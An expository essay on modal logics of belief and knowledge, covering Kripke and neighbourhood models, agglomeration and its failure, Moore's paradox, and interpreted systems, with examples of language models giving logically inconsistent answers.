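# Modal logics of belief and commitment over conjoined claims in AI systems

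## Belief, commitment and conjunction in possible-worlds models

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. Logicians add an operator such as B, read as "the agent believes that", to ordinary logic and work out which inferences with that operator are sound. Philosophers developed the main systems in the mid-twentieth century with human thinkers in mind, and computer scientists and economists later adopted them. In all the standard systems, an agent that believes p and believes q also believes "p and q", but it is much less clear whether this holds for AI systems.

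Suppose a company sets up an assistant to answer questions about its backup service. A customer asks whether the backup runs every night, and the assistant says yes. In a separate conversation, another customer asks whether the backup covers email, and the assistant again says yes. A third customer asks whether the backup runs every night and covers email, and the assistant says no. Any two of these answers could be true together, but not all three.

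The example is invented, but researchers have recorded similar lapses. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* introduces a benchmark of 3,200 test suites for cases where a language model affirms some premises in separate queries but denies a conclusion that follows necessarily from them. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* reports results for eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 493 sets of logically related questions. The strongest, GPT-4.1, answered 83.0% of single questions correctly but was consistent across only 46.7% of the sets. The sets average just under four questions, and a model that made mistakes at random on 17% of questions would answer every question in a set of that size correctly only about half the time. The result therefore shows that answers to related questions often conflict, but leaves open whether models have particular trouble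 combining claims.

We can ask both what the backup assistant believes and what it is committed to. An agent is committed to whatever it is bound to accept or bring about given what it has already accepted or undertaken, whether or not it recognises this. A human clerk who had given the first two answers would be committed to the conjunction even if he had never put the two together, and a customer who relied on both answers would have a fair complaint. It is harder to say what the assistant believes. The "no" might show that it believes the conjunction is false, or only that it lacks the belief that the conjunction is true, or it might be a slip. The three answers may also come from more than one body of opinion. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats a language model this way, as a mixture of views, each with its own probability. The standard logic of belief assumes instead that there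 is one agent with one state of belief at a time.

### Worlds, propositions and accessibility

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), modern epistemic logic grew out of work between 1948 and the end of the 1950s by Rudolf Carnap, Arthur Prior, G.H. von Wright and others, who saw that talk of knowledge and belief is regular enough to set out in axioms. Hendricks and Symons (2006) point out in *Where's the Bridge? Epistemology and Epistemic Logic* that this early work lacked a suitable semantics, an account of what makes a sentence like "the agent believes that p" true or false. Jaakko Hintikka supplied one in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), using possible worlds.

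A possible world is a complete way things could be, in which every sentence of the language is either true or false. A proposition can then be the set of worlds where it is true. The proposition that the backup runs every night is the set of all worlds where it does, and the proposition "p and q", written p∧q, is the overlap of the sets for p and q. Hintikka's idea was that a state of belief separates the worlds compatible with everything the agent believes from the rest. The agent believes a proposition if it is true in all the compatible worlds. An agent with few beliefs leaves many worlds open, and each new belief rules some out.

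Hintikka worked with model sets, which are partial descriptions of worlds. Logicians now use a version of his idea built on Saul Kripke's framework. A Kripke model consists of a set of worlds, an accessibility relation, and an assignment of truth values to the basic sentences at each world. The accessibility relation can be pictured as arrows from each world w to the worlds compatible with everything the agent believes at w.

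Four clauses then fix the truth of every sentence at every world, with φ and ψ standing for any sentences, however complex:

- A basic sentence is true at w if the assignment makes it true there.
- ¬φ ("not φ") is true at w if φ is not true at w.
- φ∧ψ is true at w if φ and ψ are both true at w.
- Bφ is true at w if φ is true at every world accessible from w.

Only the last clause refers to worlds other than w. It does not require w to be among the accessible worlds, so an agent can rule out the world it is actually in.

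### A model with three worlds

In this small model for the backup service, p stands for "the backup runs every night", q for "the backup covers email", and r for "a copy goes to a second building". The actual world is w1.

| World | p | q | r | Worlds accessible from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (actual) | true | false | true | w2, w3 |
| w2 | true | true | true | w2, w3 |
| w3 | true | true | false | w2, w3 |

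What the agent believes at w1 depends only on what is true at the accessible worlds, w2 and w3. Both p and q are true at each of these worlds, so Bp and Bq are true at w1. The agent is wrong about q, which is false at w1 because the backup does not cover email. Since p and q are both true at w2 and w3, p∧q is true there too. Hence B(p∧q) is true at w1, and the agent believes the conjunction.

The sentence r is false at w3, so Br is false at w1. But ¬r is false at w2, so B¬r is also false at w1. The agent neither believes that a copy goes to a second building nor disbelieves it (disbelieving a sentence means believing its negation). A Kripke model represents having no opinion on a sentence by making it true at some accessible worlds and false at others. Not believing a sentence is therefore different from disbelieving it, so the assistant's "no" was ambiguous between ¬B(p∧q) and B¬(p∧q).

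Unlike the backup assistant, the agent in this model believes the conjunction as well as its two parts. Changing the arrows or adding worlds would not alter this, because in every Kripke model an agent that believes both parts also believes their conjunction. This follows from two principles that hold in all such models.

### Axiom K and necessitation

The first principle is axiom K:

B(φ→ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ)

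Under K, an agent that believes φ and believes that φ implies ψ also believes ψ. This follows from the clause for B. If φ and "if φ then ψ" are both true at every accessible world, then ψ is also true at each of those worlds, so Bψ holds. The argument doesn't depend on which worlds are accessible from which, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states, anyone who models knowledge with Kripke models of any type must accept K.

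The second is the necessitation rule: if φ is a theorem of the logic, then so is Bφ. The rule covers only theorems, which are sentences that logic alone establishes, so it does not imply that the agent believes everything that is true. In the three-world model, r is true at w1 but the agent does not believe it. This is consistent with the rule because r is an ordinary fact about a building. The agent does believe "r or not r", because it is true at every world and therefore at every accessible one.

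A modal logic is normal if it contains propositional logic, axiom K and the necessitation rule. The smallest normal modal logic is also called **K**. Its theorems are exactly the sentences that are true at every world of every Kripke model. Caie's *Doxastic Logic* explains that an agent modelled this way believes every logical truth and all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, which no person or machine has ever had.

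### Four further axioms

Logicians get stronger logics by adding axioms to **K**, and they have focused mostly on four axioms. Each corresponds to a condition on the arrows: the axiom holds at every world, whichever basic sentences are true there, exactly when the arrows meet the condition. In the table, □ stands for either B or "the agent knows that".

| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on accessibility |
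|---|---|---|---|
| T | □φ → φ | what the agent believes (or knows) is true | reflexive: every world has an arrow to itself |
| D | □φ → ¬□¬φ | the agent never believes both a sentence and its negation | serial: every world has at least one arrow leaving it |
| 4 | □φ → □□φ | if the agent believes something, it believes that it believes it | transitive: if arrows lead from w to u and from u to v, one leads from w to v |
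| 5 | ¬□φ → □¬□φ | if the agent does not believe something, it believes that it does not | Euclidean: if arrows lead from w to u and from w to v, one leads from u to v |

The match between T and reflexivity is the easiest to see. If w has an arrow to itself, then a sentence true at all worlds accessible from w is true at w. Without that arrow, a belief at w can be false, as with q in the model above, where w1 has no arrow to itself.

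D fails only at a world w from which no world is accessible. At such a world, "φ is true at every accessible world" holds trivially for every φ, so an agent at w would believe everything, including contradictions. One accessible world is enough to prevent this, because no world makes both φ and ¬φ true. Baltag and Renne (2016), in *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, instead write D as the statement that the agent does not believe a contradiction. The two forms are equivalent in Kripke models.

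For axiom 4, suppose Bφ is true at w, and take any world u accessible from w and any world v accessible from u. By transitivity, v is also accessible from w, so φ is true at v. Since this holds for every such v, Bφ is true at every such u, and therefore BBφ is true at w. For axiom 5, suppose Bφ is false at w. Then φ is false at some world v accessible from w. By the Euclidean condition, v is accessible from every world u that is accessible from w. Bφ is therefore false at every such u, so at w the agent believes that it does not believe φ.

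The three-world model satisfies D, 4 and 5. Every world in it has arrows to w2 and w3 only, so the agent has the same beliefs at every world. At w1, it correctly believes that it has no opinion on r.

### KD45 for belief and S5 for knowledge

The usual logic of belief is KD45, which adds axioms D, 4 and 5 to **K**. It omits T because beliefs can be false, even those of an ideal reasoner working from misleading evidence. It includes D because most authors take a well-ordered state of belief to be consistent, and 4 and 5 on the assumption that the agent has full access to its own mind.

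Adding T, 4 and 5 gives S5, the usual logic of knowledge. T holds because nobody can know what is false. The case for 4 and 5 rests on a particular picture of knowledge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with Zoe, who can hear her yard but not see it. Her hen always clucks and the dog never barks, so she can tell worlds with a hen from worlds without one, but she cannot tell a world with both animals from a world with only the hen. If arrows connect the worlds she cannot tell apart, then every world has an arrow to itself, every arrow runs both ways, and the relation is transitive. Together, these properties give S5. At the world with only a hen, Zoe knows there is a hen, does not know whether there is a dog, and knows that she does not know.

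This is a demanding idea of knowledge, and Hintikka did not share it, accepting 4 but rejecting 5. On his account, a world is open to the agent if the agent knows at least as much there as it does now. A world where the agent knows more is therefore open from the present one, but the present world is not open from there. The relation is not symmetric, so 5 fails. Girle's chapter *Epistemic logic* (2009) describes Hintikka's logic of knowledge simply as S4, the system with T and 4 but not 5. Hintikka's model sets were not Kripke models, so the Stanford entry more cautiously gives S4 for knowledge and KD4 for belief as the nearest fits. Axiom 4 has critics too, including Timothy Williamson, who argues that knowledge from slightly inexact observation does not satisfy it.

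Using S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief also causes a problem when both apply to the same agent. Suppose the agent believes everything it knows, and falsely believes that it knows p. By axiom 5 for knowledge, it knows that it does not know p, so it also believes that it does not know p. It now believes both that it knows p and that it does not, which D rules out. The combined logic therefore makes it impossible to believe falsely that one knows something, although people and chatbots often do.

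The disputes over T, D, 4 and 5 do not affect conjunction, because axiom K and necessitation remain whichever of these axioms one keeps. Together, K and necessitation imply that an agent who believes p and believes q also believes their conjunction.

### Belief or commitment

Caie distinguishes several readings of the logic, and the status of the rule depends on which one we adopt. If the logic describes actual agents, the backup assistant is a counterexample, unless we decide that the assistant did not really believe one of the two parts. If it describes idealised agents, it is safe from counterexamples, and Caie thinks there is then no deep fact about whether KD45 or some other system is right, because each describes a different idealisation. The logic can also be a norm for a rational agent's beliefs. This differs from describing an ideal agent, because an ideal agent would presumably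 believe that it is ideal, while a rational but ordinary agent should not.

Hintikka saw the difficulty from the start, writing that we cannot infer that someone knows q merely because he knows p and q follows from it, since he "may fail to see that p entails q". He proposed calling the denial of q "indefensible" for such a person. Critics disliked the word because it blames a proposition for a limit on someone's reasoning. Still, the proposal shifts the logic from what agents have in mind to what they can consistently deny, which is close to commitment in the sense used above. This reading fits the assistant rather well. Once the assistant has said yes to each claim, it cannot defensibly say no to the conjunction, whatever went on inside it, though the logic then no longer describes what the assistant believes.

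On either reading, the conjunction question has two directions. Agglomeration, or axiom C, is the principle that Bp and Bq together imply B(p∧q). Distribution, or axiom M, is the converse, that B(p∧q) implies Bp and Bq. Hendricks and Symons list a case of distribution among the obvious features of knowledge, namely that anyone who claims to know "p and q" thereby claims to know q. If the backup assistant's answers report its beliefs, it violates agglomeration. To violate distribution, it would have to say yes to the combined question and no to one of the parts, which most people would find much stranger. Every normal modal logic contains both principles, so a logician who wants to keep distribution but give up agglomeration must also give up Kripke models.

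## Why standard modal logics join beliefs, and how weaker ones do not

Distribution takes four lines to prove from axiom K and the necessitation rule:

1. (p∧q) → p (a truth of propositional logic)
2. B((p∧q) → p) (necessitation, from 1)
3. B((p∧q) → p) → (B(p∧q) → Bp) (axiom K)
4. B(p∧q) → Bp (from 2 and 3)

A parallel proof gives B(p∧q) → Bq, and the two results together are distribution. Agglomeration needs a longer proof, which uses K twice:

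1. p → (q → (p∧q)) (a truth of propositional logic)
2. B(p → (q → (p∧q))) (necessitation, from 1)
3. B(p → (q → (p∧q))) → (Bp → B(q → (p∧q))) (axiom K)
4. Bp → B(q → (p∧q)) (from 2 and 3)
5. B(q → (p∧q)) → (Bq → B(p∧q)) (axiom K)
6. Bp → (Bq → B(p∧q)) (from 4 and 5)
7. (Bp∧Bq) → B(p∧q) (from 6)

If the backup assistant believes p and believes q but does not believe p∧q, then either it does not believe the conditional in line 1 of the proof, which breaks necessitation, or it believes a conditional and its antecedent but not its consequent, which breaks K.

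Beliefs also join for a semantic reason, which the three-world model illustrated. In a Kripke model, a claim is believed at w when it is true at every world that w's arrows reach. If p and q are each true at all of those worlds, so is p∧q, and it is therefore also believed at w, wherever the arrows point.

### Logical omniscience

The same steps work for any number of beliefs and any conclusion they imply. Suppose p₁, p₂, …, pₙ together imply r. Then (p₁∧…∧pₙ) → r is a theorem, so the agent believes it by necessitation. If the agent believes each of p₁ to pₙ, it also believes their conjunction by repeated agglomeration, and so believes r by K. The agent therefore believes every logical consequence of its beliefs.

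The rules and printed digits of a sudoku with one solution can be written as a long list of propositional sentences, and the solution follows from them by propositional logic. An agent in a Kripke model that believes the rules and the digits therefore believes the solution too. A person may need half an hour to find it, and a program that only stores the rules and the digits has not solved the puzzle.

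Removing logical omniscience from **K** would leave only propositional logic. Orlandelli (2019), in *Sequent Calculi and Interpolation for Non-Normal Modal and Deontic Logics*, gives a single rule that yields all of **K** when added to propositional logic: if φ₁, …, φₙ together imply ψ, then Bφ₁, …, Bφₙ together imply Bψ. When n is zero, the rule is necessitation. This rule is logical omniscience written as a rule of inference. To drop agglomeration but keep some of **K**, we have to split this rule into weaker ones.

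### Systems E, M, C and N

The smallest piece is the congruence rule: if φ and ψ are logically equivalent, then Bφ and Bψ are equivalent too. Propositional logic with this rule alone is system E. An agent that obeys only E need not believe any tautology, or either half of a conjunction that it believes. Logicians build stronger systems by adding any of three axioms:

- M: B(φ∧ψ) → (Bφ∧Bψ), which is distribution
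- C: (Bφ∧Bψ) → B(φ∧ψ), which is agglomeration
- N: B⊤, where ⊤ is any tautology

Adding the axioms to E in different combinations gives eight logics, from E itself to EMCN. Dalmonte, Grellois and Olivetti (2019), in *Intuitionistic non-normal modal logics*, note that EMCN, the strongest, is the same logic as **K**. N amounts to necessitation given the congruence rule, because every theorem is equivalent to ⊤.

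Axiom M amounts to the monotonicity rule: if φ implies ψ, then Bφ implies Bψ. If φ implies ψ, then φ is equivalent to φ∧ψ, so an agent that believes φ also believes φ∧ψ by congruence, and therefore ψ by M. Axiom K follows from M and C. An agent that believes φ and believes φ→ψ also believes their conjunction by C. That conjunction implies ψ, so the agent believes ψ by monotonicity.

An agent that obeys M and N but not C believes all tautologies and everything that follows from any one of its beliefs. It can fail to believe a consequence of its beliefs only when that consequence depends on two or more of them together.

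### Neighbourhood models

A neighbourhood model replaces the accessibility relation with a list, for each world, of the propositions the agent believes there. As before, a proposition is a set of worlds. Bφ is true at w if the set of worlds where φ is true is on the list at w. Without further conditions, the list can contain any propositions, so believing some propositions never requires the agent to believe another.

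Each axiom holds under a matching condition on the lists. The table includes the two versions of axiom D.

| Axiom | In words | Condition on the list at each world |
|---|---|---|
| M | whoever believes a conjunction believes both halves | closed under supersets: if X is on the list, so is every set that contains X |
| C | whoever believes two sentences believes their conjunction | closed under intersection: if X and Y are on the list, so is their overlap |
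| N | the agent believes every tautology | the set of all worlds is on the list |
| ¬B⊥ | the agent does not believe a contradiction | the empty set is not on the list |
| Bφ → ¬B¬φ | the agent never believes both a sentence and its negation | no set is on the list together with its complement |

The condition for C is the easiest to check. The sentence p∧q is true exactly where the sets for p and q overlap, so an agent that believes p and q also believes p∧q if that overlap is on its list. Orlandelli states a completeness result due to Brian Chellas. The theorems of E are the sentences true at every world of every neighbourhood model, and each added axiom restricts the models to those that meet its condition.

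In E, neither version of D implies the other. If the list contains only a set X and its complement, the agent believes both a sentence and its negation without believing a contradiction. If the list contains only the empty set, the agent believes a contradiction but does not believe both a sentence and its negation. Adding C rules out the first case, because the intersection of X and its complement is the empty set, and adding M or N rules out the second.

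Kripke models correspond to a special kind of neighbourhood model. If R is the set of worlds accessible from w, the agent believes exactly the sets that contain all of R. The list of believed sets is closed under supersets and intersection and contains the set of all worlds, so M, C and N all hold. If C is not required, the list can contain several small sets, none inside another, and each can support its own beliefs.

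Even the weakest of these systems keeps congruence, the rule that an agent that believes a sentence also believes every equivalent sentence. Neighbourhood models cannot separate equivalent sentences, because those sentences are true at the same worlds. The models can therefore represent an agent that fails to combine its beliefs, but not one that believes a sentence and fails to recognise it in an equivalent form.

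### The majority model

The smallest interesting failure of agglomeration needs three worlds, a, b and c. At every world, the agent believes a proposition if it is true in at least two of the three. The letters p and q mean what they did in the backup example.

| World | p | q | p∧q | ¬(p∧q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | true | true | true | false |
| b | true | false | false | true |
| c | false | true | false | true |
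| Believed? | yes | yes | no | yes |

The agent believes p and believes q, but it does not believe p∧q, because p∧q is true only at a. It believes ¬(p∧q), which is true at b and c. These are the backup assistant's three answers if we read its "no" in the strongest way, as disbelief in the conjunction.

Every other principle of KD45 holds in this model; only agglomeration fails, and K with it. M holds because a set containing a majority of the worlds still does when we enlarge it, and N holds because a tautology is true at all three worlds. Two majorities of three worlds always share a world, so no two of the agent's beliefs contradict each other. The list is the same at every world, so axioms 4 and 5 also hold. For example, if the agent believes φ, then Bφ is true at all three worlds, so the agent believes Bφ too.

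But the agent's three beliefs p, q and ¬(p∧q) cannot all be true, though any two of them can. A Kripke model cannot represent this difference between pairwise and joint consistency for a finite set of beliefs. If there is an accessible world, all the agent's beliefs are true at it, and if there is none, the agent believes contradictions.

We can picture the agent as a committee of three advisers, each with a complete set of opinions, that adopts any opinion most of them hold. The model also fits an agent that gives each world a probability of one third and believes whatever is more likely than not. *Non-normal modal logics* likewise rejects agglomeration for an operator that expresses likelihood, and *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) uses neighbourhood models for a related notion of belief.

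### Pairwise and joint consistency

In *Introspection, Normality and Agglomeration*, Klein, Gratzl and Roy (2015) study agents of this kind, with M, N and D but without C. In a talk on the paper, they defend pairwise consistency as a reasonable demand on agents with limited resources and reject agglomeration as unreasonable. They object that agglomeration creates clutter, because an agent with twenty unrelated beliefs would also have to hold more than a million conjunctions of them. Pairwise consistency requires no additional beliefs, and an agent that violates it must have at least one false belief.

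The clutter objection is weaker than it seems because these agents still obey M. An agent that believes p must also believe "p or q", "p or r" and so on without end, as well as every tautology. Gratzl and colleagues point out that the agents are otherwise logically omniscient. An agent short of memory would have as much reason to give up M as C. The stronger reason to drop C is that it spreads errors, since a single false belief makes every conjunction containing it false.

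Logicians can strengthen pairwise consistency by degrees. Given M, D rules out conflicts between any two beliefs. The formula (Bp∧Bq) → ¬B¬(p∧q) also rules out any three beliefs that cannot all be true. The majority model violates this formula. A similar formula with three beliefs on the left rules out conflicts among four, and there is a corresponding formula for every larger number of beliefs.

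No formula in this language expresses the requirement that some world makes all of the agent's beliefs true, however many there are. Suppose there are infinitely many worlds, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the agent believes of each number that it is not the actual world's number. Any finite number of these beliefs can be true together, but they cannot all be true, and every formula mentions only finitely many sentences.

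Gratzl, Klein and Roy therefore add a second operator, written J here. Jφ is true if φ is true at every world where all the agent's beliefs are true. J is normal, so it agglomerates even though B does not. Unbounded joint consistency is then axiom D for J. The extended logic is complete, and it is also decidable, so a program can always determine whether a given sentence is a theorem.

J comes close to commitment, since it covers whatever follows from the agent's beliefs taken together, whether or not the agent has drawn the conclusion. In the majority model, no world makes all the beliefs true, so Jφ holds for every φ, including contradictions. An agent can hold jointly inconsistent beliefs without trouble as long as nobody joins them, but if J defines commitment, the agent is committed to every claim.

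### Knowledge without positive introspection

The majority model shows that a logic without agglomeration is possible. Klein, Gratzl and Roy reached such a logic from a theory that was not designed to produce one. Robert Stalnaker had proposed a combined system in which knowledge obeys the logic S4 and five principles tie belief to it:

- The agent never believes both a sentence and its negation.
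- It believes whatever it knows.
- If it believes something, it knows that it believes it.
- If it does not believe something, it knows that it does not.
- If it believes something, it believes that it knows it.

The last principle makes this a very strong kind of belief, which *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2016) describes as subjective certainty. Stalnaker derived all of KD45 for belief, including agglomeration, from these principles. He also used them to show that the agent believes φ exactly when its knowing φ is compatible with everything it knows.

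Stalnaker accepted axiom 4 for knowledge (positive introspection) only provisionally, and Williamson's argument about inexact observation counts against it. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* (Klein, Roy and Gratzl 2017) shows that the consequences of dropping it depend on what else one keeps. If one keeps the five principles, the logic of belief is still exactly KD45, and beliefs still agglomerate. If one instead takes the equivalence as the definition of belief, agglomeration fails. With positive introspection, the two starting points give the same system.

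The counterexample has four worlds. Here the arrows stand for knowledge, so the agent knows whatever is true at every world accessible from its own.

| World | p | q | Worlds accessible from it | Known there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | false | false | v1, v2, v3 | neither p nor q |
| v2 | true | false | v2, v4 | p |
| v3 | false | true | v3, v4 | q |
| v4 | true | true | v4 | p, q and p∧q |

At v1, world v2 is compatible with everything the agent knows, and at v2 it knows p, so by the definition it believes p at v1. It also believes q at v1, because v3 is compatible with everything it knows there, and at v3 it knows q. It does not believe p∧q at v1, because the only world where it knows p∧q is v4, and no arrow leads from v1 to v4.

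Positive introspection would add the missing arrow from v1 to v4, because it makes accessibility transitive and arrows already lead from v1 to v2 and from v2 to v4. The agent would then believe the conjunction. The same argument works in general. Under the second starting point, knowledge must obey a further axiom that keeps beliefs from contradicting each other. This axiom requires any two worlds accessible from a given world to lead to a common one. With transitivity, the common world is accessible from the starting world, and the agent still knows there whatever it knows at either of the two worlds, so at the starting world it believes the conjunction.

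The four-world model breaks one of Stalnaker's five principles, that an agent knows when it lacks a belief. The agent does not believe p∧q at v1, but it does at v2, from which v4 is accessible. Since v2 is compatible with what the agent knows at v1, it does not know at v1 that it lacks the belief. In this setting, then, the agent whose beliefs fail to join draws every consequence of each single belief but has imperfect knowledge of its own beliefs.

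Under the second starting point, M, N and D are a complete logic of belief only for sentences in which no B occurs inside another. The full logic needs an infinite series of further conditions, the first of which rules out believing a sentence of the form "p, and I do not believe p". The talk gives M, N and D as the complete logic, which Klein and colleagues corrected in 2017.

They also show that the resulting beliefs cannot in general all have high probability. Their construction extends the majority model to n basic beliefs, with one world for each pair, where only that pair is true. Any two beliefs are therefore true together at some world, so D holds. But because exactly two beliefs are true at each world, their probabilities sum to 2, and at least one has probability at most 2/n. Three beliefs can each have probability 2/3, as in the majority model, but an agent with a hundred believes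 something that is at most 2% likely.

### Moore's sentence

In 1942 the philosopher G.E. Moore drew attention to sentences such as "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did", which are absurd to say but can be true. In the three-world model of the backup service, a copy does go to a second building and the agent has no opinion about whether it does, so "A copy goes to a second building, and the agent does not believe it" is true.

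The agent itself cannot believe such a sentence if it obeys distribution, D and 4. Suppose that it did:

1. B(p∧¬Bp) (supposition)
2. Bp (distribution, from 1)
3. B¬Bp (distribution, from 1)
4. BBp (axiom 4, from 2)
5. ¬B¬Bp (axiom D, from 4)

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, so the supposition is false. The proof does not use agglomeration, and an agent in the majority model cannot believe Moore's sentence either.

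Without axiom 4 the proof stops at line 3. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, gives a Kripke model with two worlds, each accessible only from the other, where p is true only at the second. At the second world the agent does not believe p, because p is false at the first, so Moore's sentence is true there. Only the second world is accessible from the first, so at the first world the agent believes Moore's sentence. Axiom 5 does not rule out this belief, since Yamada also gives a three-world model in which D and 5 hold and the agent believes the sentence.

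The belief is necessarily false in these models. If the agent believes "p, and I do not believe p", it believes p by distribution, which makes the second half of the sentence false. Distribution alone therefore prevents anyone from believing Moore's sentence truly, but preventing the belief altogether also requires D and 4.

Axiom 4 for belief is sufficient but not necessary to prevent an agent from believing "p and I do not believe p". In the logic that Klein and colleagues derive from the second starting point, 4 fails for belief, but the agent still cannot believe this sentence. If it did, then by the definition of belief there would be an accessible world where it knew both that p and that it did not believe p. Since the agent believes what it knows and everything it knows is true, it would both believe p and not believe p at that world.

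### How language models judge Moore's sentence

Moore observed an absurdity in speech, whereas the proof concerns belief. The usual explanation is that someone who asserts p represents herself as believing it, then denies believing it in the second half of the sentence. If so, the sentence should not be absurd when she only reads it aloud without asserting it.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models follow this pattern. They ran eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with reasoning off and on. They used 200 propositions, such as "the side gate is closed", to build three kinds of sentence: Moore sentences ("…, but I don't believe that"), coherent sentences ("…, but that's okay") and contradictions ("…, but it isn't"). They told the model that a speaker called Robin had sincerely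 made the statement, and asked in five wordings whether the statement made sense.

With reasoning on or off, every model except Haiku with reasoning on accepted the coherent sentence most often, Moore's sentence less often and the contradiction least. People rank the sentences in the same order. Reasoning lowered acceptance of Moore's sentence in every family, but unevenly. With reasoning on, Qwen and Haiku rejected it, while K2 and Gemma still accepted it about half the time. Rewording the sentence or inserting other claims between its halves did not raise acceptance in any family, which counts against the idea that the models had only memorised its wording.

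In a further test, Robin said the same words, but as a student who had to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. The figures are the changes, in percentage points, in the share of "yes" answers when Robin read the sentence aloud instead of asserting it.

| Sentence | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, first half read from the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| Coherent sentence | +6 | +15 |
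| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", not on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

The classroom setting has little effect on the other two sentences, so most of the rise comes from Robin no longer vouching for the first half.

Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reach these verdicts by reasoning about the speaker. They described twelve situations that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing. For each situation, a model rated how likely Robin was to say Moore's sentence and each of three alternatives. In separate prompts, it rated how likely each situation was, given that Robin had said a particular sentence. A model that reasons about the speaker should rate a situation as likely, given Moore's sentence, only if it also rates Robin as likely to say that sentence in that situation.

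The two sets of ratings mostly did not match. Of the situations where a model ruled the sentence out for Robin as speaker, it still rated between 2% and 34%, depending on the model family, as possible sources of the sentence when it was the listener. With reasoning on, the range rose to between 27% and 58%. Many mismatches involved cases like the one where Robin has evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but cannot bring herself to trust it. Most models had her say that the skywalk was not safe, yet as listeners they attributed Moore's sentence to someone in her position.

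The written reasoning suggests how the models reached their verdicts. Moore's paradox was named in 47% of the 1,741 reasoning traces. When the prompt gave no context, the models rejected the sentence in 70% of the traces by citing the paradox or the rule that sincere assertion implies belief. In no trace did a model use Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she could properly assert. A language model sorted the traces, and written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so this is weaker evidence than the mismatched ratings. Most of the models were also fairly small, at 36 billion parameters or fewer where the size is public, and larger ones may do better.

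The experiments test what models think Robin can sensibly say, not whether the models' own beliefs satisfy axiom D or 4. Testing that would require checking whether a model that asserts p also denies, when asked separately, that it believes p. It would also require deciding which of the model's answers or internal states count as beliefs.

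## How a possible-worlds model is attached to a machine

Anyone who applies a Kripke model to a machine has to say what the worlds are and which arrows connect them. Computer scientists found a way to do this in the 1980s to reason about networks of processors that each see only part of what is going on. Engineers already said that a processor knew things, such as that a message had arrived. Halpern and Moses gave this talk a precise meaning in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), and Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi developed the method in their textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge* (1995). These models are called interpreted systems.

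### Global and local states

A global state consists of the local state of each machine and the state of the environment, such as messages in transit, at one moment. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, suggests that the local state should contain whatever information the machine may use to choose what to do. This could be the contents of its memory or a record of everything it has observed. A run is a sequence of global states over time, and a system is a set of runs, normally all those that could occur.

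The worlds of the model are the global states as they occur in these runs. An arrow connects two worlds when the machine's local state is the same in both. The machine therefore knows φ if φ is true at every world where it has its current local state. As in the example of Zoe and her hen, arrows connect the worlds the agent cannot tell apart, so the logic of this knowledge is S5.

Moses illustrates the definition with four computers in a row, each holding a number. The first must print the largest number and nothing else. It holds 75 and receives the message "100" from its neighbour. If every computer passes along the larger of its own number and the one it has received, the first computer knows that 100 is the largest. If each computer reports only its own number, the first cannot know this, because a computer further along might hold 150. The message is the same in both cases, but the other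 machines run different programs. *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* makes the general point that a local state alone does not determine what a process knows, because that also depends on which other runs are possible.

None of this requires the machine to represent or reason about worlds. As Moses remarks, the agent may be a ten-line program, and the designer ascribes knowledge to it from outside.

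### A machine with two sensors

Suppose a machine monitors a cold store. A thermometer sets register a to 1 when the store is too warm, and a switch sets register b to 1 when the door is open. Otherwise, each register is 0. Each register lights its own lamp, and nothing in the machine reads both. Let p be "the store is too warm", q "the door is open" and r "someone is inside". The machine's local state is the pair (a, b), and there are eight worlds, two for each local state.

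| Local state (a, b) | Worlds with this state | p | q | p∧q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | w1 (someone inside), w2 (nobody inside) | true | true | true |
| (1, 0) | w3 (someone inside), w4 (nobody inside) | true | false | false |
| (0, 1) | w5 (someone inside), w6 (nobody inside) | false | true | false |
| (0, 0) | w7 (someone inside), w8 (nobody inside) | false | false | false |

At w1 the machine's state is (1, 1), so the only worlds to consider are w1 and w2. p and q are true at both, so the machine knows p and knows q. It also knows p∧q, although no component stores, computes or displays the conjunction. It does not know r, because r is false at w2.

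The result changes if we treat the two halves of the machine as separate agents. The thermometer half's local state is just a. At w1 it cannot rule out w3 and w4, where the door is shut, so it knows p but not q. The door half knows q but not p, and neither half knows the conjunction. Halpern and Moses say that a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know that fact. *Philosophical Aspects of Multi-Modal Logic* gives the corresponding rule for arrows, which is that an arrow connects two worlds for the group only if an arrow connects them for every member. Two worlds agree on the pair (a, b) exactly when they agree on a and agree on b, so the whole machine's knowledge is the distributed knowledge of its halves. The machine knows the conjunction because we defined the agent to include both registers.

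The sensors in this example never fail. If the thermometer could stick at 1, there would be a world where a is 1 and the store is cold, and the machine would never know that the store was too warm. We can still give it beliefs by drawing arrows only to worlds with the same local state where the sensors work. As long as each local state occurs in at least one such world, this gives KD45. The machine can now be wrong about the temperature, but it still believes every conjunction of its beliefs.

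### Knowing without being able to use it

Suppose the owner wants a siren that sounds only when the store is too warm and the door is open. Moses's paper defends the general principle that if φ must be true whenever an agent performs an action, then the agent must know φ whenever it performs that action. If the agent did not know φ, there would be a world where φ is false and the agent's local state is the same. Since the agent acts on its local state, it could perform the action there too, which would violate the requirement.

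Whatever sounds the siren must therefore know p∧q. A siren wired only to the thermometer register does not know this and would sometimes go off with the door shut. The owner can fix this by adding a small circuit that reads both registers. But the machine as a whole already knew p∧q before the owner added the circuit, and it knows no more about the store afterwards. The definition cannot distinguish a machine that can act on the conjunction from one that can't.

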